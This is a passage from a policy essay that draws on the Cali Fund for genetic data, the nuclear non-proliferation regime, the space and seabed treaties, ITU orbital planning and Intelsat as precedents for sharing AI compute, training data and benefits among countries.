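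This works, though slowly, when someone has to collect a physical sample of a plant. It fails once a researcher publishes the plant's DNA sequence in an open database, because a foreign company can then download the sequence without obtaining the plant or contacting the country's government. Ramakrishnan and Rao argued in *"Open" Databases Undermine Access and Benefit Sharing* (2023), a briefing for the Third World Network, that such databases weaken countries' claims to a share of the benefits.

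The convention's members considered tracing each sequence to the product it ended up in but abandoned the idea, recognising in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2022) that tracking and tracing all such data "is not practical". One product may draw on comparisons among thousands of sequences, and unrelated organisms often share the same stretch of DNA. The members still encouraged researchers to label sequences with their place of origin, but a label doesn't show who used the sequence or what it was worth.

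They decided instead to keep the databases open and have companies that profit from such data pay into a common fund, whether or not anyone could link a product to a particular sequence. The Cali Fund opened for this purpose in February 2025. It asks firms in drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant and animal breeding for 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $1 billion in profit would contribute $10 million by either measure. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year.

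The UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085 by October 2026, about a quarter of the price of one AI chip, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three small companies. Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two more had pledged a total of $3,571. At the end of 2025, the fund had only TierraViva's $1,000 and $7 in interest, less a $10 fee, and had paid nothing out, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026).

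The main reason is that nobody has to pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country has a law to encourage payment, or is even discussing one. Companies also worry about how the fund will spend the money, and that they will have to pay both the fund and a national government for the same data. The drug industry federation's more basic objection is that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use data to discover medicines.

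Countries discussed the fund again at a conference in Yerevan in October 2026 and agreed on all the major texts there, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, also called *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the rates unchanged and voluntary. It would let the fund issue certificates to companies that pay, which might reassure them that they won't have to pay twice. The fund could make payments before the next conference, in 2028, only if it had raised $150 million.

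Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, because governments may still create conditions in which companies contribute. That is reasonable, since governments could, for instance, make payment compulsory. But the fund has attracted only three small contributors in twenty months, which is a fairly discouraging result for voluntary payment.

### What carries over to training data

Tracing is in some ways easier for AI. A developer generally knows which files it trained on, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But knowing that a dataset was used doesn't show how much it contributed to the model.

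The obvious way to measure a dataset's value to a model is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. This is expensive, and it gives odd answers when datasets overlap. Suppose two archives hold nearly the same Swahili newspapers. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so each appears worthless, yet removing both makes the model noticeably worse at Swahili. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, addresses this by averaging a dataset's effect over every possible combination of the others. But 20 datasets have over a million combinations, and an exact answer would need a training run for each. Researchers have approximations that need less computation, but two reasonable methods can disagree, and a country that got the lower figure would contest it.

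Developers also train new models on text generated by older ones. A Swahili archive may therefore have shaped a new model through an older one, even if the new model's developer has no copy of it.

A charter meant to secure payment for data already in circulation would do better to separate access from payment, as the Cali Fund does, but make payment compulsory. Thirteen companies signed the frontier commitments in New Delhi, so a handful of governments could reach most of the money in AI, whereas the Cali Fund relies on voluntary payments from firms in several industries around the world. Landry's worry about competitors who don't pay would shrink if the same few laws covered all of them. But the most important of those laws would be American, and the current US administration opposes far milder kinds of global governance. The rate would also need some thought, because a charge on profits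 would collect nothing from developers that are still making losses.

An AI fund would then need a rule for dividing its money. The Yerevan draft would send half of the Cali Fund's payments to developing countries and others moving to market economies, mostly according to an index of how much biodiversity they have, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Neither share depends on whose sequences companies used. An AI fund might divide its money according to income and the number of people who speak languages that models handle badly. A country could then receive money even if no developer had used its data. This is probably the right result, but it is aid based on need, so supporters could no longer claim that developers are paying each country for what it contributed.

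The Nagoya Protocol's older method of requiring consent before access suits data that nobody has released yet. A national broadcaster with forty years of radio recordings can withhold them until a developer agrees to provide money, GPU-hours or a copy of the finished model. It could also let the developer train on the broadcaster's premises, so that the recordings never leave. A small archive may struggle to negotiate good terms, since it may have one lawyer and the company dozens. Governments could help by agreeing on a standard contract, which would cost little and would not require anyone to value individual recordings.

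## What the nuclear agreements show about sharing a dangerous technology

Companies can ignore a voluntary fund for genetic data with few consequences. The nuclear agreements are a stricter precedent, because inspectors check compliance and nearly every country has joined. Several proposals for conditional access to AI copy them. Governments promised to share reactors, fuel and knowledge with countries that promised not to build nuclear bombs. The record since 1946 shows how far each side kept its promises.

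### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that his country would give it up on certain terms. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with the supply of uranium.

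Other countries could get licences from the authority for the safer uses: running research reactors, making radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generating power. The authority would lease them "denatured" material, altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. Baruch warned that the public seemed to overestimate this precaution.

International ownership would also have made cheating easy to recognise. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, any government with its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have needed to work out what the plant was for. But Baruch also wanted to spread the authority's plants around the world, and he estimated that a government that seized one could have a bomb within 12 months. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no country could veto.

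The veto clause was Baruch's main addition to an earlier American report, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic".

The order of events was just as contentious. Under the American plan, other countries would accept controls first. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy only when the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons by treaty first and then discussing how to check that countries were obeying it. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while its rival was still armed, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether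 anyone else was building a bomb.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. Most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the veto was the Soviets' main protection against being outvoted. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device to preserve the American monopoly.

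Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables showing that he later approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If Gromyko was right, better terms would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

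### Atoms for Peace and the missing fuel bank

By 1953 the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, and President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the nuclear powers to contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a "bank" run by an international agency. The agency would allocate it to farming, medicine and electricity, especially in "power-starved areas". He saw it as a great virtue that the plan could begin without an agreed system of worldwide inspection, the issue over which Baruch's proposal had failed.

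Eisenhower's chief aim, according to *Looking back*, an essay by Fischer, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was to reduce American and Soviet nuclear stocks until neither country had enough for a decisive surprise attack. Fischer writes that when the agency opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to be achieved soon.

Delegates approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956. That month Eisenhower (1956), in *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*, offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. He also promised to match whatever the other members contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20, so the matching promise came to 70 kilograms.

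The agency never became the main supplier of nuclear fuel, partly because the United States was already supplying other countries directly. Eisenhower's 5,000 kilograms came out of 20,000 he had set aside for "friendly nations". By then he had agreements with 37 of the countries at the conference and was negotiating with 14 more. A government could get a reactor, fuel and training in a single deal with Washington, and the Americans could choose their customers and win business for their companies. Going through the agency meant also dealing with its board of governors, and offered neither side much in return.

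Countries also did not have to give the agency anything. Article IX of the statute, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), lets members supply such quantities "as they deem advisable". Prospectors then found much more uranium than governments had expected, and nuclear power took longer to become competitive, so few countries needed a special source of fuel.

In 1958 Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for natural uranium for a research reactor, and the agency sold it three tonnes that Canada had donated. A compute bank would work much like this, and the agency's statute has suitable rules for allocation. Before approving a project, the board must consider the equitable distribution of resources and the "special needs of the under-developed areas", according to the copy of the statute in the Gesetzblatt der DDR. The rules made little difference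 because the agency had so little to allocate.

### How safeguards work

The agency became much more important as an inspector. Its safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where it is, and reports every movement. Inspectors visit to count and weigh the material, put seals on containers, review camera footage and take samples. If the figures don't match, the government has to explain why.

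The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Eisenhower's offer of 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 would therefore have been enough for about 200 bombs if all of it had been in highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors originally checked only the reactors or materials that a supplier or recipient had placed under safeguards. After 1970, most countries accepted checks on everything they declared. Because these checks relied on declarations, inspectors didn't discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, though some of it was close to buildings they had visited for years. Many countries have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

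The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), reviewing Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, points out that the agency has to share nuclear technology while deterring weapons programmes, but has no means to stop a government that cheats. The agency can't punish a country itself, but its board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

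### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everyone else. Four of its articles set out the bargain between the two groups.

| Article | Who promises | What they promise | How precise it is |
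|---|---|---|---|
| II | Countries without nuclear weapons | Not to make or acquire them | A clear ban |
| III | The same countries, and all suppliers | To accept safeguards, and to export nuclear material only under safeguards | Detailed agreements with the IAEA |
| IV | All members | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and join in the "fullest possible exchange" of technology | No quantity, price or date |
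| VI | All members, but mainly the five nuclear powers | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | No number of warheads and no deadline |

Countries without nuclear weapons therefore accepted verifiable duties in return for promises that nobody could measure. A safeguards agreement reproduced by Law Insider covers nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" in the countries that signed it. No similar document sets the number of reactors a supplier must help to build. An AI agreement would have the same imbalance if it set a FLOP limit for recipients but offered only "support" in return.

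Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only four nuclear-armed states are outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

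It is less clear that access to civilian nuclear technology persuaded countries not to build nuclear weapons. Many gained more from knowing that their neighbours had also renounced the bomb. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection and faced American pressure. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract attention and leave a country more exposed to sanctions. Both findings suggest that the terms of access, and what a country stands to lose, matter more than the amount of help.

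### How India turned a research reactor into a bomb

India's first nuclear test shows what can happen when the terms for sharing nuclear technology are weak. In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a 40-megawatt research reactor, as part of an aid programme for Asia. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised both countries that it would use what they supplied only for peaceful purposes, but it did not agree to inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

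The reactor, later called CIRUS, started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself, so Canada could not control the reactor by withholding fuel. Like any reactor of this kind, it turned some of its uranium into plutonium. To extract the plutonium, India opened a chemical plant in 1964 that used a process the United States had made public in the 1950s. American laboratories had also trained many Indian scientists.

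On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing about six kilograms of plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Its government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. That claim was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States and the Soviet Union were studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing gas, and Article V of the NPT deals with sharing the benefits of such explosions. But Canada and the United States had told India before the test that they would not accept this interpretation.

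Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976. India lost help with its power programme for decades, but it kept the reactor, the plutonium and the trained people. It had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty. In 1998 it tested several more devices, this time openly as weapons.

Canada had supplied only part of what India needed. The rest came from a published process, India's own uranium and years of training, none of which a supplier could take back. A supplier of AI chips would face a similar difficulty if a country combined the chips with open models and its own engineers. The supplier would also need to define "peaceful use" before delivery and arrange for someone to check compliance.

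### The suppliers' group and the complaint against it

The countries that sold nuclear technology responded by coordinating their rules. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began meeting in London, and in 1978 they published common guidelines. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and makes decisions by consensus. It has no treaty, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws.

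At first the group required safeguards on the items its members exported and asked members for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make bomb material. In 1992 members agreed to make major nuclear sales only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the first rules even during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear powers and each feared losing sales if it acted alone.

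Many developing countries have complained ever since that the suppliers changed the terms of the bargain without them. They had signed a treaty promising the fullest possible exchange of technology, and then the suppliers decided which technology they could have. Stauffacher writes that people in the Global South widely regard the access side of the treaty as "under-delivered".

The suppliers can reply that Article III already required safeguards on exports, and that Article IV protects peaceful uses only if they are consistent with the promise not to build bombs. They can add that Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. This is a good answer for enrichment plants, which few countries need. Russia supplied Iran's Bushehr power station without one. It provides the reactor's fuel and takes it back after use, so Iran can generate electricity without keeping the plutonium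 in the used fuel.

The complaint is much harder to answer in India's case. In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. India accepted safeguards on its civilian reactors but kept its weapons and stayed out of the NPT. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now buy reactors and fuel, while countries that had renounced the bomb received nothing extra for their restraint. An AI agreement that made a similar exception for a valuable customer would have trouble keeping its other members.

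Supplier rules explain only part of the gap in access. About 30 countries produce nuclear power, and Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa. Most African governments could not have afforded a reactor costing billions of dollars, and many of their power grids are too small for one.

### The fuel bank and the aid budget

The IAEA got a working fuel bank in 2019, 66 years after Eisenhower's speech. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a typical large power reactor. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for at least 20 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by Warren Buffett, offered the first $50 million in 2006, provided that governments gave $100 million more. That money came from the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway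 and Kazakhstan.

The bank is for emergencies. A country can apply only if:

- something has interrupted its supply of fuel for a power reactor, and it cannot replace it through the market or another government
- it has a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear activities, with no unresolved problems over compliance
- it pays the market price in advance

No country is known to have used the bank. Supporters can argue that it still works as insurance, since a country that trusts it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant. But the market has usually supplied fuel without it, and one reactor load is a very small reserve for more than 400 reactors worldwide. The uranium is also stored as a chemical compound, which a specialised factory has to make into fuel rods that fit the customer's reactor. A supplier that controlled the only suitable factory could still cut the customer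 off.

Poorer countries get more from the agency's technical cooperation programme, which pays for training and equipment. Much of this support is for uses other than power stations, such as treating cancer with radiation, breeding hardier crops and controlling insects by releasing sterile males. In the mid-2020s the agency has asked for roughly €90 million to €100 million a year for its main aid fund to help about 150 countries and territories, an average of around €600,000 each.

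Members' compulsory dues cover most of the cost of safeguards, which exceeds €150 million a year, but the aid fund depends on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long asked for aid that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". An AI agreement could avoid this imbalance by funding access and inspections from the same compulsory budget. That budget would not need to be large, since €95 million would buy about 27 million GPU-hours at international cloud prices, around ten times Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's yearly need.

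### The failed review conference of 2026

NPT members meet every five years or so to review how the treaty is working. At the 2026 conference in New York, diplomats from 130 of the treaty's 191 members failed to agree on a final document, as had happened in 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but decided not to put the last one forward because he saw no consensus.

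Iran was a very important reason the 2026 NPT Review Conference stalled, Viet said. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping a line in the draft that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The United States accused Iran of stockpiling uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose while denying inspectors access. By October the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council.

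Both complaints affect whether the bargain is worth joining. Other countries cannot rely on the promises of a member that stockpiles material close to weapons grade and keeps inspectors out. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors may also notice that safeguards did not prevent Iran's facilities from being bombed.

The nuclear powers did little better at keeping their own promises. Revisions during the conference removed the draft's call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and its criticism of countries that were expanding or modernising their arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but most of that reduction came from decisions and agreements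 between Washington and Moscow.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the failure did not cancel anyone's obligations. Countries must still accept safeguards. But no review conference has agreed on a full final document since 2010, and the next conference is in 2031, so members with a complaint about access will have gone at least 21 years without an agreed answer. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, lists peaceful uses among the subjects that still divide members. The Arms Control Association warns in *Out of the Ashes* (2026) that the review process is "becoming irrelevant".

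### How far compute resembles nuclear material

| | Nuclear material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium is fairly common, but turning it into bomb material is hard | Very few companies can make advanced chips, and demand exceeds supply |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research, mostly at specialised sites | Useful in almost any office, school or laboratory |
| Ownership | Mostly governments in the 1950s | Mostly private companies |
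| Pace of change | Material made in 1960 could still be used in a bomb | Chips lose ground to newer ones within a few years |
| Detectability | Radioactive, and often leaves traces | Large data centres are visible, but copied models are not |
| Peaceful and dangerous use | Measurable differences in type, purity and quantity | The same chips, and sometimes the same model, can do both |

Whether a government owns a resource makes a large practical difference to how easily it can share it. American law reserved nuclear material for the government until 1964, so Eisenhower could offer 20,000 kilograms of it without asking any company. An American president could not do the same with compute that companies own.

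Uranium stored in a cylinder in Kazakhstan can still be good fuel decades later. AI chips become outdated too quickly to store like this, so a compute reserve would need contracts for time on working machines.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are easier to tell apart for uranium than for AI computing power, but the gap between them is still small. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Reaching 5% takes around 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, because most of the effort goes into the early stages, so suppliers worry about enrichment plants even when the owner says they are for electricity. Inspectors can, however, measure the enrichment of a sample, and the physics does not change. Someone inspecting an AI developer could know how much computation it had used and still not know what the resulting model could do, and any threshold would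 become outdated as algorithms improved.

Data centres can also serve both civilian and military customers. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the computing supported one side's military operations. The damage disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A shared data centre would need rules about military customers, because their use of it might make it a target and endanger the computing that other countries' hospitals rely on.

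The best argument for the analogy is that both technologies depend on physical equipment that few countries can make, so governments can control the equipment without trying to control what people know. The UN Atomic Energy Commission reached this conclusion about uranium and thorium in 1946, because nuclear fuel could be made only from them, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ansari argues that inspectors of compute can rely on equipment that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it. IAEA seals work the same way, and the agency has been useful for decades even though it can't guarantee that nobody will cheat.

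The best argument against using the nuclear agreements as a precedent for AI is that a finished AI model can be copied. A country that receives reactor fuel cannot duplicate it, and India needed years to turn its reactor's output into a bomb. Someone who steals a dangerous model can run it the same day on much less hardware than its developer used for training, and pass copies to anyone. Counting chips would not reveal where the copies had gone. Dennis and colleagues observe that software generally spreads more easily than physical technology, which makes access easier to widen but weakens any agreement that depends on containment.

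This objection is strongest against sharing the weights of dangerous models. It matters much less for a few hundred chips in a university, or for a model that stays on its developer's machines while people elsewhere use it. Hosted access is fairly close to Russia's arrangement at Bushehr, because the customer gets the service and the supplier keeps control of the part that could be misused. It also leaves the customer just as dependent on the supplier, and that dependence is why some countries wanted their own enrichment plants.

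## What the space and seabed treaties show about sharing a common resource

In the space and seabed negotiations, governments tried to divide places that nobody owned, mostly before anyone could use them, whereas the nuclear powers had been sharing reactors and fuel they already controlled. The governments agreed fairly quickly that every country should benefit, but they began to argue when poorer countries asked who would have to give what.

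### The promise in the Outer Space Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty while racing each other to the moon. Article I, reproduced in the ILA American Branch's *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967), requires the exploration and use of space to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", however poor or scientifically undeveloped, and leaves every country free to explore and use it. Article II, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's copy, prohibits national appropriation of the moon or any other part of space, including "by means of use or occupation".

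Article II has held up well, since no government has claimed territory on the moon. Article I has been much less useful to countries without rockets, because it does not specify what anyone owes them. Lawyers call a place that is open to all and owned by none *res communis*. *Regulating Space Resource Activities* (Azevedo 2023) repeats an old criticism that the equality in this arrangement is only formal, because only countries with the "ways and means" can bring anything back. Open-weight models are similarly limited for countries without chips.

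The Outer Space Treaty had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, including the United States, Russia and China (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space*, 2025). Joining did not require any of these three countries to give up anything it was using.

### The Moon Agreement and the common heritage principle

Developing countries wanted a firmer rule and found it in the common heritage of mankind, the principle that a resource belongs to no state and its benefits are to be shared among all. Azevedo identifies equitable sharing as what *res communis* lacks.

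The 1979 Moon Agreement applies the principle to the moon and the rest of the solar system, except Earth. Under Article 11, no state, company or person can own the moon's surface or its "natural resources in place" (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Moon Agreement*). The parties must set up an international regime to govern mining when mining "is about to become feasible". One purpose of the regime would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had helped explore the moon.

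Even this left the hardest part for later. Need and contribution favor different recipients, and the agreement does not say how much weight each should get. It also delays the negotiation until a few countries are about to make money and know what sharing would cost them. That is the worst time to negotiate, because governments find it easier to agree on a share when none of them knows who will be paying.

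The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984 and had only 17 parties at the start of 2025. The United States and Russia did not sign, mainly because of the common heritage clause, according to LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. China has not joined either. France and India signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024.

Opponents reasonably objected that a company deciding whether to develop lunar mining equipment could not know what share of its earnings a future regime would take. Supporters could answer that the agreement does not forbid mining and only obliges its members to negotiate. But a known levy of 2% might have frightened investors less than an unspecified share, which is hard to plan around.

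### How developing countries lost the argument over space benefits

In 1988 developing countries got the sharing of space benefits onto the agenda of a UN legal subcommittee. *The 1996 UN-Declaration on "Space Benefits"* (Benkö and Schrogl, 1996) describes the debate from the perspective of two members of the German delegation, which was on the winning side.

For three years the subcommittee mostly exchanged questionnaires. In 1991 nine developing countries proposed a set of principles that the two Germans described as aiming at "forced cooperation" and an automatic transfer of money and technology from North to South. The industrialised countries refused to discuss them. A milder version in 1993 also failed. In 1995 Germany and France offered their own text, and Brazil, which had a space programme and less interest in redistribution, took over as leader of the developing countries. The two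 groups merged their drafts in 1996.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space* leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" (paragraph 2). Countries with space programmes "should contribute" to cooperation on terms acceptable to both sides, and contracts should respect intellectual property. The declaration repeatedly mentions the needs of developing countries but sets no minimum contribution.

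Benkö and Schrogl thought this would also benefit developing countries by encouraging them to prepare their own projects instead of waiting for rich countries to send technology. Shikoh Gitau gives African governments similar advice about GPUs, and India's idle chips are evidence for it. The United States also shares valuable resources voluntarily, letting anyone use GPS for free and, since 2008, giving away its Landsat satellite images.

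A well-prepared country still has no claim on anyone under the declaration. The space negotiators took eight years to reach this position, while the New Delhi working group reached much the same one in less than four months.

### The Artemis Accords

The United States has since won much wider support for a text that does not promise to share proceeds. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) began with eight signatories, who described them as a "political commitment". Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

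In Section 10 of the Artemis Accords, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". A company could therefore keep what it dug up, even though its government could not own the ground. The signatories also promise to tell the UN about their extraction and to share scientific results, but the promise to share results does not cover private companies unless they are working for a signatory.

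Section 11 provides for temporary "safety zones" around equipment, where other operators should give notice and coordinate before starting work. The signatories also promise to respect free access, but the first operator to reach a small patch of useful ice could in practice have exclusive use of it for years.

Russia and China dispute the American reading of the 1967 treaty. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *For All Mankind* (2023) quotes a Russian complaint at the UN about attempts to "legalize at the national level" the appropriation of minerals. But at least nine of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties, including Australia, Chile and the Netherlands, have signed the Artemis Accords. They evidently consider the two agreements compatible, or value a place in American missions more than a share of hypothetical mining income.

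| Text | What it offers other countries | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Use of space for the benefit of all, with no method or amount | 116 |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | An equitable share of mining benefits, under a regime yet to be negotiated | 17 |
| Space benefits declaration, 1996 | Cooperation on terms each country chooses | Adopted by the General Assembly, with no signatures needed |
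| Artemis Accords, 2020 | Scientific data and coordination, but no share of the proceeds | 77 |

Governments are still discussing space mining at the UN. A working group hopes to agree on recommended principles by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting that April. A speaker at the same session, apparently from the American delegation, said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements". Countries hoping for royalties from lunar mining are unlikely to get them soon.

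### How every country got a place in orbit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has reserved orbital positions for each of its 194 members. This is an important exception to the pattern readers might see in the table, that rich countries abandon any promise as soon as it becomes specific.

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites in this orbit must keep some distance apart if they use the same frequencies for the same area, or their signals interfere, so the number of useful positions is limited.

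The ITU's usual rule is close to first come, first served. A government files its plans for a satellite, negotiates with governments that filed earlier, and gains protection against interference from anyone who files later. In the 1970s developing countries feared that by the time they could afford satellites, rich countries would have taken the best positions. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the orbit above them, but other governments rejected the claim as a breach of Article II.

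ITU members chose to reserve positions instead. They agreed plans for television satellites in 1977 and 1983, and for general communications in 1988. The 1988 plan gave each country at least one position and 800 megahertz of radio spectrum, enough to serve its own territory. A country doesn't have to launch by any deadline to keep its position. When it is ready, it sends the ITU the technical details of its satellite and converts the reserved position into a working one.

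Most countries have never put a satellite into the position reserved for them under the 1988 plan. A large communications satellite can cost several hundred million dollars to build and launch, and having a reserved position does little to reduce that cost. A government that needs capacity can rent it from a commercial operator instead.

Rich countries and companies kept adding satellites near the reserved positions, and some of the older television positions became hardly usable because of interference. In 2019 ITU members gave the worst affected countries priority in obtaining replacements, and dozens applied, most of them African. The plans do not cover low orbits, where SpaceX's Starlink network now operates thousands of satellites, and no country has a reserved share there.

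An unused right can still have value if its owner can trade it. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 orbital positions in the late 1980s under the ordinary first-come rule. It kept six after other members objected, and leased some to foreign operators. Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru jointly held a position but could not afford a satellite to fill it, so they let the European company SES use it in return for some satellite capacity.

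Critics fairly accused Tonga of speculating in a public resource, since it had no plan to use 16 satellites itself. But a rule against any transfer would have left the Andean countries' orbital position empty. Limiting the length of leases and requiring part of the payment in satellite capacity would deal with most of the abuse while still letting poor countries benefit.

### Intelsat and shared satellites

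Intelsat's members shared the satellites themselves. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for satellite communications to be available to all countries without discrimination. Three years later, 11 countries signed interim agreements to build a single global system. Later members included many that could not have afforded a satellite alone, which makes Intelsat a closer precedent for shared compute than the orbital plans.

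Members paid for the system in proportion to their investment shares, which also determined their votes on the governing committee. Comsat, a private company that the US government had chosen to represent it, began with a 61% share and also managed the system. Important decisions required Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the Americans could block any of them but needed some foreign support to act.

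Other members accepted this because the United States had most of the technology, but they insisted on renegotiating. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each member's investment share rose and fell with its use of the system, with a minimum of 0.05%. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, whatever its investment. Separate assemblies gave each country one vote on broader matters. Comsat gave up its role as manager during the 1970s, and its share fell steadily as other countries made more use of the satellites.

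Intelsat charged everyone the same rate for the same kind of service, so countries with little traffic did not pay a higher rate. Poorer members benefited most from this rule. Intelsat also leased spare capacity cheaply for domestic use. Algeria became the first country to lease it in 1975, and used it to connect Saharan towns that would have been expensive to reach by cable. A compute pool could easily do both by charging a single price per GPU-hour and offering idle hours at a discount.

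Intelsat's near-monopoly helped fund equal prices. Members had to consult the organisation before setting up a rival international system that might do it significant economic harm. But in 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in the national interest, and the first private competitor launched a satellite in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took much of the traffic on the busiest routes. Competitors could serve the profitable routes and leave the rest to Intelsat.

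An American law passed in 2000 pressed Intelsat to privatise, and it became a private company in July 2001. Its owners sold it to investment firms in 2005, and SES bought it in 2025. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, still has 149 members. It does not own the satellites, but it oversees the company's remaining public-service duties, including affordable connections for the countries most dependent on Intelsat.

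Critics see Intelsat's privatisation as the loss of a public asset, though competition brought down prices and members received shares in the new company. Intelsat ran a useful global service for 37 years, with the United States as its largest owner. William MacAskill's proposed AI project would copy Intelsat's voting system but not its service to poorer members.

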